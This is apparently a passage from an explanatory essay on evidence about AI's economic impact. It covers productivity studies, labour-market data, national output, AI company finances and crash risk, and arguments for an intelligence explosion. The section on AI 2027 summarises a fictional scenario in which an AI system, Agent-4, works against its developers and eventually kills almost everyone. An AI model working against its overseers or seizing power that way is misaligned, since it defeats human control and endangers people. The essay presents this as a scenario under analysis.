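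METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken. METR calls the results very weak evidence for the size of the speedup and is redesigning the study. Programmers' refusal to give up a tool is some evidence that it helps, though those in the first trial liked AI too.

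Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but again rely on people's unreliable beliefs about how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more *valuable* their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Value can rise less than speed because people start doing things that AI makes quick. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, even though the project hardly needs it.

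Even the lower estimates may be too high. METR received replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed, and its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

### Customer support

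The best evidence of a productivity gain comes from technical support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 people, mostly from the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. An assistant built on GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's models, suggested replies they could use, edit or ignore.

The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had a limited budget and only two trainers. The researchers could therefore compare how workers' performance changed after they got the tool with how it changed over the same months for workers who didn't yet have it. Problems solved per hour rose by 15%, from a starting average of about two. Acemoglu used an earlier version of this result, 14%, in his growth estimate. Managers chose who got the tool first, which could have biased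 the comparison, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

Less skilled workers solved 30% more problems per hour. The most skilled gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. The developers had trained the assistant to favour the habits of the company's best staff, so it seems to have passed those habits on to everyone else. Workers kept some of the gain even when the software broke down, which suggests they had learned from it. But a company can bring its weaker staff closer to its best only once, so this kind of gain raises output without making it grow faster every year.

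Whether an AI tool appears to help can depend on what is measured. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where an AI assistant drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of each after-sales chat. Staff with the assistant finished chats faster and got better ratings, but their customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

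The best-rated fifth of Alibaba's staff did worse with the AI assistant. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers came back for more help. Ni and colleagues doubt that these workers trusted the AI too much, since they used it less than others. They were handling several chats at once, and after using the tool they spent longer away from each conversation and answered more slowly. A company might therefore do better to give the assistant only to its weaker staff.

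### Whole projects

These studies measure people working with AI, whereas the Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures what AI can do alone. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project took 28.9 hours of human work and cost $633, though the medians were only 11.5 hours and $200.

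An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer did. Three human judges then compare the two results and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, now the highest score, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

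A sixfold rise is fast progress, but 15.8% is still too low for most clients to hand over work without checking it. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If a client spent that much trying it on every project, the average saving would be about $100 per project (15.8% of $633), less than the $150 spent. A client would do much better by guessing which projects suited the AI, or by having it produce drafts for a professional to finish. The index does not count half-finished work.

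Checking AI's work also takes a lot of effort. For one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge to score the projects, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the share human judges passed, though it ranked the models in roughly the right order.

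The projects that take people longest were no harder for AI than the short ones. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and took only minutes to finish others that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons therefore shouldn't be used to predict which freelance jobs AI will take over first.

The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, physical labour or results that take months to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that a high score wouldn't show that AI could do a whole digital job, because the projects come with clear instructions and everything needed to complete them. But the index also includes a lot of 3D design and video, which may be harder for AI than ordinary office work. It's hard to tell which of these biases is larger for most office jobs.

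### What executives report

A firm might speed up many tasks and still produce no more, for instance if staff spend the saved time on low-value work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports the largest international survey of firms. Nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia answered it between November 2025 and January 2026.

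In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, about nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. More than two-thirds used AI regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. They predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

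A gain of 1.4% over three years is a little under half a percentage point a year. This is several times what Acemoglu expects, a third of the Goldman Sachs forecast, and far below explosive growth.

The survey is good evidence against large effects in most firms before 2026. It is weaker evidence against small ones, because few executives could detect a 1% change in productivity amid everything else that affects a firm over three years. The three-year period also began when almost no firm used language models. Executives might not know how much their staff use AI, especially on personal accounts. Executives seem to have erred towards reporting no effect, whereas METR's programmers overstated it, so the true effect may well be somewhere between what the two groups reported.

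OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the spread of AI "surprisingly slow" given what is possible, according to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (February 2026). In the last quarter of 2025, 38% of American employees told the polling company Gallup that their workplace had integrated AI, about the same as in the previous quarter.

A more dramatic but much less reliable number comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT's NANDA project. News stories cited it as showing that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. The NANDA researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. That sample is small and was not chosen to represent companies in general.

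The 95% also includes companies that never ran a pilot. In the researchers' figures, 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific business task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into successful use. So about a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and a 75% failure rate is not very surprising for new business software. General-purpose chatbots did better, with about 40% of organisations putting them into use.

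Success also required a measurable benefit within about six months, and many useful tools would fail that test. The report attributes the failures to tools that don't learn from feedback and recommends networks of agents, which the NANDA project develops. The report is reasonable evidence that early custom tools often disappointed their buyers, but the 95% figure shouldn't be used as a failure rate for AI projects.

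### Jobs and young workers

Denmark has unusually good data on jobs because researchers there can link surveys to official records of everyone's pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked the two for 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, including software development, accounting and teaching. They compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

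Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the data rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Users said they saved about 3% of their working time. If half of all workers saved that much and used the saved time as productively as the rest, output per hour would rise by 1.5% in total, close to what the executives predict for the next three years. This estimate is probably too high for the whole economy, because the study chose occupations where chatbots should help most.

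Some of the saved time went into new work that AI had created. About 8% of workers had new tasks because of chatbots, including teachers who had to check whether students had used ChatGPT for homework. The study's main weakness is that its surveys ended in late 2024, before AI agents could do much.

American payroll data are more worrying for people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to track employment by age in occupations ranked by how much of their work AI could affect. The same researchers' latest figures are in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

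Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap for experienced workers, and the researchers see no widespread loss of jobs.

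Firms mostly seem to have hired fewer beginners rather than dismissed workers. The drop is largest in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, and in jobs that depend on knowledge found in textbooks and manuals. Experienced workers did better in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice. We would expect a model trained on text to have this effect, and the gap between beginners and experienced workers kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so high rates probably don't explain all of it.

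But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they take education into account, some of the differences began before AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the ADP data. Estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to the choice of method. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but the size of the effect is unknown and may be well below 19%.

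The Danish result is consistent with this, because a firm can hire fewer beginners without changing the pay or hours of its current employees. The American gap has also grown since the Danish data ended.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, measured how much the mix of occupations across the whole job market had changed since late 2022, or roughly how many workers would have to switch occupations to restore the earlier mix. It found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). The mix had changed only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and the change had begun before ChatGPT. The measure would detect mass unemployment among office workers, but it would hardly change if employment fell sharply among young people in occupations exposed to AI, because they are only a few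 percent of the workforce.

According to Business Today's *US jobs paradox*, American employers cited AI for 116,175 job cuts in the first eight months of 2026. That was about 22% of all the cuts they announced, and already more than twice the number attributed to AI in all of 2025. It is about 14,500 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people a month that US employers have typically laid off or dismissed in recent years. Companies have a reason to blame AI, because it sounds better to investors than weak sales do, but others may cut jobs because of AI without saying so.

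Pay has held up better than hiring. The jobs website Indeed found that advertised pay in AI-exposed jobs had risen 5.7% more than in other jobs since ChatGPT's release, after allowing for changes in the mix of occupations. The difference falls to 2.4% after allowing for seniority, and it's much smaller for beginners. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division in a survey of American executives. The executives expect little overall job loss soon, but they report falling demand for clerks and rising relative demand for skilled technical staff. Large companies expect AI to reduce their workforces, while small ones expect modest growth.

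### National output

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, faster than in most recent years. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), Axios attributes the latest upward revision to consumer spending and AI-driven business investment. AI contributed to this growth mostly through spending to build it, rather than through its use.

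Gross domestic product (GDP) includes new buildings and equipment, so building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody finds a profitable use for its computers. If a company spends $5 billion on American construction and $10 billion on imported chips, GDP rises by $5 billion, because statisticians count the chips as investment and then subtract them as imports. The benefit of using the data centre comes later, if customers produce more with the same effort.

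Output per hour is a better guide to that benefit, though it also rises when more people work in very productive industries such as chip design. In the third quarter, American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That is faster than the average of about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but it is at the low end of the range for the past two years, when AI use was growing fast. If AI were already having a large effect, one would expect productivity growth to have risen over that period.

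These figures can rule out some forecasts but not others. Productivity growth often varies by a percentage point or more from year to year, so nobody could detect the 0.1 points a year that Acemoglu's estimates imply. Goldman Sachs expected AI to add 1.5 points a year once it was widely adopted. If AI were adding that much now, productivity would be growing by only 0.6% a year without it, which seems unlikely. There is also no sign of double-digit growth.

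Labour's share of income has fallen. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of American income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Theories of automation predict a fall like this, since more income goes to the machines' owners. But the share had been drifting down for decades before ChatGPT, and high profits at chip makers and other technology companies would lower it even if no worker lost a job to AI.

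National statistics miss some of AI's benefits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. Most of that is not in GDP, because many people use chatbots for free. Such estimates are rough because they depend on asking people how much they would want in return for giving up a service. Even if this one is right, it equals only about 0.6% of a $30 trillion economy.

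### The Solow paradox and the J-curve

Economists saw the same pattern with computers. In 1987 Robert Solow, who won a Nobel Prize that year for his work on growth, wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". This puzzle became known as the Solow paradox, and David tried to explain it with the history of electric motors. Fortune revived Solow's line when the NBER survey came out.

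Productivity growth finally rose in the mid-1990s, partly because factories were making better chips and computers and partly because firms such as retailers had reorganised around them. The increase faded after about ten years. Enthusiasts can point out that slow growth early on did not mean computers were useless, and skeptics can point out that the gains were modest and temporary when they came.

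Erik Brynjolfsson (who also worked on the customer support and payroll studies), Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered an explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Reorganising around a new technology is an investment, but accountants mostly treat it as an ordinary cost. Suppose a firm of 100 people has ten of them spend a year rebuilding its processes around AI. The firm sells less for the same number of hours worked, so its measured productivity falls. Later the new processes raise sales and measured productivity rises, producing a J-shaped curve.

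For total factor productivity, the size of the error is roughly

hidden growth = (*i* × growth of uncounted investment) − (*k* × growth of uncounted capital)

Here *i* is uncounted investment as a share of output, and *k* is the share of income that comes from the stock firms have built up through that investment. Early on, investment grows fast and the stock is small. If *i* is 1% and investment grows by 50% in a year, while *k* is 1% and the stock grows by 20%, official growth is 0.3 percentage points too low. Later, investment levels off and the stock is large. If *i* is then 2% and investment grows by 3%, while *k* is 4% and the stock grows by 10%, official growth is about 0.3 points too high. After adjusting for uncounted investment related to computers and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated that American productivity in 2017 was about 16% higher than official figures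 showed.

The same formula limits how much AI-driven growth the statistics could be missing now. Uncounted investment lowers measured growth only while it is increasing, and by no more than its yearly increase as a share of GDP. For the statistics to miss one percentage point of American growth a year, firms' spending on reorganising would have to rise by about $300 billion every year. Spending on data centres doesn't count towards this, because it is already in GDP. Nobody has measured the total for AI, but increases that large would be surprising if nine executives in ten have seen no effect on their firms, even allowing for what executives don't know about work lower down. The statistics may be missing a few tenths of a percentage point of growth because of the J-curve, but they are unlikely to be missing a boom.

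The theory is also convenient, since weak productivity figures can always mean that the gains are still to come. But there are at least two ways to test it. First, firms that reorganised around AI early should outperform similar firms that did not. If they still haven't after about five years, the theory will look doubtful, because routines built around a particular generation of AI go out of date quickly, and an investment that has earned nothing by then probably never will. National figures provide a second, slower test. Once spending on reorganisation stops growing, it will no longer hide the gains, and official productivity growth should rise well above its earlier rate, even in industries that neither build AI nor supply data centres. If growth stays near 1.5% to 2%, the gains were small.

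A rise in productivity would not prove the theory, because better models could raise productivity without any reorganisation. Hanania's question may have a simpler answer, which is that most of the detailed studies are older than the systems he has in mind. The Danish surveys ended in 2024, METR's first trial used models from early 2025, and the executives answered before agents could reliably do a day's programming. The payroll data, which run to June 2026, show the widest gap so far. Skeptics have been right about AI's effects up to 2025, but these studies can't show how much work agents are already changing in late 2026.

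## Would a financial crash prove the skeptics right?

Researchers have so far measured small productivity gains from AI, but investors have invested expecting large ones. If those large gains don't arrive, or if they go to customers as lower prices, AI companies could fail and much of the stock market could fall with them. Several skeptics have predicted such a crash for years, and many readers would take it as proof that the skeptics were right about AI in general.

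### Why the business might fail

In *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* (2023), Marcus compared generative AI's revenue, rumoured to be hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with the $29 billion valuation of OpenAI alone. He accepted that revenue could grow a thousandfold but called that speculative. He expected programmers and marketers to keep paying but other customers to become discouraged because the models made things up. If nobody could fix that, he thought, generative AI probably wouldn't earn a trillion dollars a year.

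He soon added his warning about price wars, which matter because profits are very sensitive to prices. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. PitchBook estimates that a margin below 35% would cut the company's fair value by 70% to 81%. At a 44% margin, a service that sells for $100 costs $56 to provide. If a rival forced the price down by 15%, to $85, and the cost stayed the same, the margin would fall to 34%, just below that threshold. However, computing gets cheaper every year, so the cost might also fall.

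In June 2024, Jim Covello, then head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve to justify about a trillion dollars of planned spending. The early internet replaced expensive ways of doing things with cheap ones, as when Amazon sold books without paying for shops. Covello thought AI did the reverse by using very expensive technology to replace low-paid work. Zitron's complaint about OpenAI's running costs is similar.

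Some of the money also comes from suppliers. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company that then spends it on chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid for anything. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it sold another $26 billion privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Several of these companies supply Anthropic's computing. Such deals can be sensible, because a supplier knows the business well. But they concentrate risk, since a fall in demand for AI would reduce the supplier's sales and the value of its investments at the same time.

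### What the accounts show

The table uses figures for the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which cites reports on a presentation to investors. Anthropic's come from its filing with the US financial regulator, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
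|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | About 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $0.6 billion |
| Costs per dollar of revenue | $2.09 | $1.03 |

OpenAI's results fit Zitron's forecast so far. In one quarter, its costs fell from $2.50 to $2.09 per dollar of revenue, but its loss still grew because costs rose by about $4.1 billion and revenue by only about $3.3 billion. Some of those costs are for research and training, which OpenAI could cut, but it might then fall behind.

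Anthropic's results fit less well with the claim that models cost too much to run. In the first half of the year, it spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 55 cents per dollar of revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It lost money in the third quarter mainly because it rented $5 billion of computing at short notice, which costs much more than a long contract, and recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without those charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion.

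Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion, made headlines. About nine-tenths of that loss was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders can exchange for shares. If the shares promised for a note rise in value from $100 to $200, the company must record a loss of $100, even though it has paid no money. Most of the reported loss therefore reflects investors' growing enthusiasm, so it is poor evidence that the business is failing.

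Skeptics and enthusiasts read these accounts differently. Marcus says the AI companies have never been demonstrably profitable, apart from one Anthropic quarter that he attributes to a craze for heavy AI use and to subsidies from Elon Musk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and notes that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year.

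The larger risk is Anthropic's spending commitments. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts these at $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace. To keep computing at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of about $129 billion that year, almost double the current pace. A company whose quarterly revenue has grown twelvefold in a year could manage that, but not if growth stops.

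### The missing $20 billion

In September 2026 news organisations reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion, but in October the figure turned out to be $50 billion. Annualised revenue is a short period's sales, often a month's, projected over a year, so a fast-growing company's figure is higher than what it has earned.

Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the gap came from how sales through partners such as cloud computing companies were counted, not from lost sales. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. The profit is the same either way. The higher figure was an attempt to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would be under Anthropic's method.

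The correction also affects the table above. If the 70-to-50 ratio held throughout the third quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion would become $14 billion under Anthropic's method, and Anthropic's lead would shrink from 70% to about 21%.

Chip funds fell 2% to 3% on the day of the news, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*. The episode is a good reason to distrust leaked revenue figures, but it isn't evidence that demand for AI was falling.

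### How much revenue would repay the investment?

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* cites a JPMorgan projection of about $700 billion in data centre funding for 2026, and $5 trillion to $7 trillion for the capacity built from 2026 to 2030. If investors want a yearly return *r* and the equipment lasts *n* years, then

yearly repayment = investment × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

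revenue needed = yearly repayment / share of revenue left after other costs

The table applies this to the $700 billion, assuming a 10% return and no resale value. The other costs include electricity, staff and research.

| Life of the equipment | Yearly revenue needed if half is left after other costs | If 30% is left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $442 billion | $736 billion |
| 6 years | $321 billion | $536 billion |
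| 10 years | $228 billion | $380 billion |

At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $108 billion a year. That is well short of every figure in the table, but these buildings also run search engines, advertising and ordinary cloud services. Much also depends on how long the equipment stays worth using, which nobody knows yet, because a newer chip can make an older one uneconomic while it still works perfectly.

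Repaying the whole five-year programme would be much harder. If $6 trillion of equipment were in use at once, lasted six years and left half of its revenue for repayment, it would need to bring in about $2.8 trillion a year. That is 2.3% of last year's world output of $118 trillion. Customers won't keep paying more for AI than it adds to their income, so repayment depends on how much AI raises growth, which economists dispute. If AI adds about 1% to GDP over a decade, as Acemoglu estimates for the United States, investors on this scale will lose a lot of money. If it adds the 7% that Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023, customers could afford to pay.

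### The falls of November 2026

Skeptics have found it hard to predict when a crash would come. When Nvidia's shares were down 17.75% for the year, Marcus suggested in *GenAI’s day of reckoning may have come* that the bubble was deflating, but the shares later recovered. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that in a bubble "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth" (quoted in Lichtenberg 2025, *‘It’s almost tragic’*).

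By mid-November 2026 the case looked stronger. Over six months, Nvidia's shares had fallen 29%, Oracle's 35%, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, 54%. On November 13 Marcus wrote that this looked like a bubble popping. He admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected and that his timing could be wrong again. He was especially worried about Nvidia's financing of its own customers. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after a scandal, and Marcus thought his successor might be less willing to rescue companies such as Nscale, another computing supplier, which had reportedly promised more than it could pay for.

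Some of the fall had little to do with whether AI works. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) attributes the October sell-off partly to doubts about returns on data centres and partly to rising interest rates. Marcus himself names Huang's troubles and the American midterm elections as causes.

Nvidia took part in the private sale after all. Marcus also thought that Anthropic, which had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. Five days later the company sold shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering on record. That price did value it at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it might have to issue. But trading opened the next morning at $111.50, and *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) put its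 value at around $2 trillion. The share price rose by a third overnight with no change in the technology, so it is a poor measure of what the technology can do.

### Railways and the internet

In the 1840s British investors poured money into railways. Share prices more than halved between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had approved. But the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850, and it changed where people lived and what they could buy. In the internet crash, the Nasdaq share index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value. But internet use also kept growing, from about half of American adults in 2000 to about two-thirds by 2005.

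These examples are favourable, since people remember the bubbles that left something useful behind. Investors also bid up digital collectibles in 2021, and the crash that followed fairly reflected their value. A crash can happen whether or not a technology turns out to be useful, so it should change opinions only a little.

Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to transform society or to change it little. They think a crash within a few years is 90% likely if AI will change little, and still 60% likely if it will be transformative, because exciting technologies tend to attract too much money. If a crash comes, the chance that AI will change little rises from 50% to 60%. If none comes, it falls to 20%. The percentages are illustrative, but anyone who confidently predicts a crash should treat its absence as stronger evidence than its arrival.

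High revenue is weak evidence too. It shows that customers expect a benefit, but they may be wrong or may be paying mainly to keep up with competitors. Anthropic's existing customers had increased their spending about ninefold in a year, but some of that may be the craze for heavy use that Marcus describes. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the company estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules, probably including rival developers training models on Claude's answers. Revenue can also understate the benefit, since only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it. Studies of what firms actually get from AI are better evidence than either sales or share prices.

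### What a crash would change

A crash would make it harder to pay for larger models. Marcus cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop. JPMorgan expected data centres to need more than $1.4 trillion of funding in 2030, which was more than markets could then supply even without a crash. Companies with large profits from other businesses, such as Google and Microsoft, could continue for longer than OpenAI. But even very profitable companies now want outside money. In October, Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion from shareholders.

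AI companies could not simply cut their spending to match. Reuters reported that Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of an earlier $518 billion spending plan even if it did not use the computing. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. If no other money came in, that would cover less than two years of commitments at the coming year's rate. If a large developer defaulted, the losses would spread to the companies that had borrowed to build its data centres, and then to their lenders.

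A crash would probably slow progress in AI. The skeptics' forecast of modest change might then come partly true because the money ran out, even if they had been wrong about what the models could do. Some people who fear advanced AI would welcome the slowdown. Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, and a crash could cause that without any agreement between rivals.

Existing models would still work, however, and a crash could help them spread. Bankrupt railways left embankments and tunnels that lasted for generations, and failed telecoms companies left optical fibre that later carried cheap video. AI chips age much faster, but for a few years anyone who could pay for electricity might rent computing very cheaply. Free chatbots might become rarer if their owners could no longer afford to lose money on them. A hospital or law firm that was already getting good results from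 AI would have little reason to stop using it.

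## Why do doomers and utopians expect so much more?

Doomers and utopians give less weight than skeptics to the slow spread of earlier technologies, mainly because AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals and law firms to adopt it. Both camps expect AI to do more and more AI research, speeding up progress until it produces superintelligence, which can then remake the world. A skeptic has to refute only one of these steps to reject the forecast.

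### From I. J. Good to *AI 2027*

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the core of the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses the cleverest people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", on the condition that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Utopians mostly expect people to build a machine that docile, and doomers expect them to fail.

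I. J. Good's argument started from a machine that already beats people at everything. Later versions start with AI that is merely good enough at programming and research to be useful. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish traces *AI 2027* back to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper "Situational Awareness".

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through five AI systems. Agent-1, which OpenBrain finishes training in late 2025, is very good at helping with AI research. Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and never stops learning. Agent-3 follows a few months later and no longer has to think in written words. By September 2027, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed.

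OpenBrain's staff then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. In one ending, the company carries on because a Chinese rival is close behind, and by 2030 its AI has killed almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and builds models whose reasoning people can follow, and abundance follows.

### The condition for an explosion

AI can speed up AI research a great deal without causing an intelligence explosion. If it doubled the pace of research once and never raised it further, ten years of progress would take five, but progress would not keep accelerating. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up research by more than the rising difficulty of the next improvement slows it down.

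Suppose progress comes in doublings of capability. After each doubling, researchers using the better AI work *s* times as fast. But they have already used the easy ideas, so the next doubling takes *d* times as much work. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × *d* / *s*

Progress accelerates only if *s* is larger than *d*. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that each doubling makes research twice as fast.

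| Work needed for each new doubling | Time taken by the first four doublings | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much as the last | 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months | Speeds up |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12 and 12 months | Steady |
| 2.5 times as much | 12, 15, 18.8 and 23.4 months | Slows down |

If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as much work as the last, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within four years. That can't happen, so something would have to stop the process, and the important question is how far AI would have come by then. If each doubling takes 2.5 times as much work, progress slows down even though AI helps enormously with its own research.

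Skeptics object that AI research takes experiments as well as thought. Researchers test their ideas by training models, which ties up expensive chips for hours or weeks. Suppose experiments take half of all research time and AI speeds up only the other half. If AI makes that half twice as fast, research as a whole becomes only 1.33 times as fast. With each doubling taking 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next one would take 13.5 months instead of 9. Even a far more capable AI could never make research more than twice as fast. Jones makes the same argument about weak links in the whole economy.

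One reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments, and more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more of them. *AI 2027* also accounts for the shortage of computing power for experiments. Its 300,000 AI copies, working at 50 times human speed, amount to some 15 million researchers, but it assumes they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50 times. That figure is a guess, and a guess of 5 would have made the scenario much less dramatic.

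In its September report on its own research, OpenAI says computing power may become a more important limit as others shrink. It also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. METR's speedrun experiment is a small example of the same problem, because agents had to run a compute-heavy test of every idea.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

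AI clearly does a lot of the work at the leading companies. Besides the rise to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that some of this may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

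Finishing a task is also different from making a discovery. The researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said a person had come up with the main idea, but it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. According to Infobae, those working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Researchers complained that agents lack "research taste", though one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

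A survey question gives a rough value for this help. When asked what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, OpenAI's researchers gave a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, that answer means 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive.

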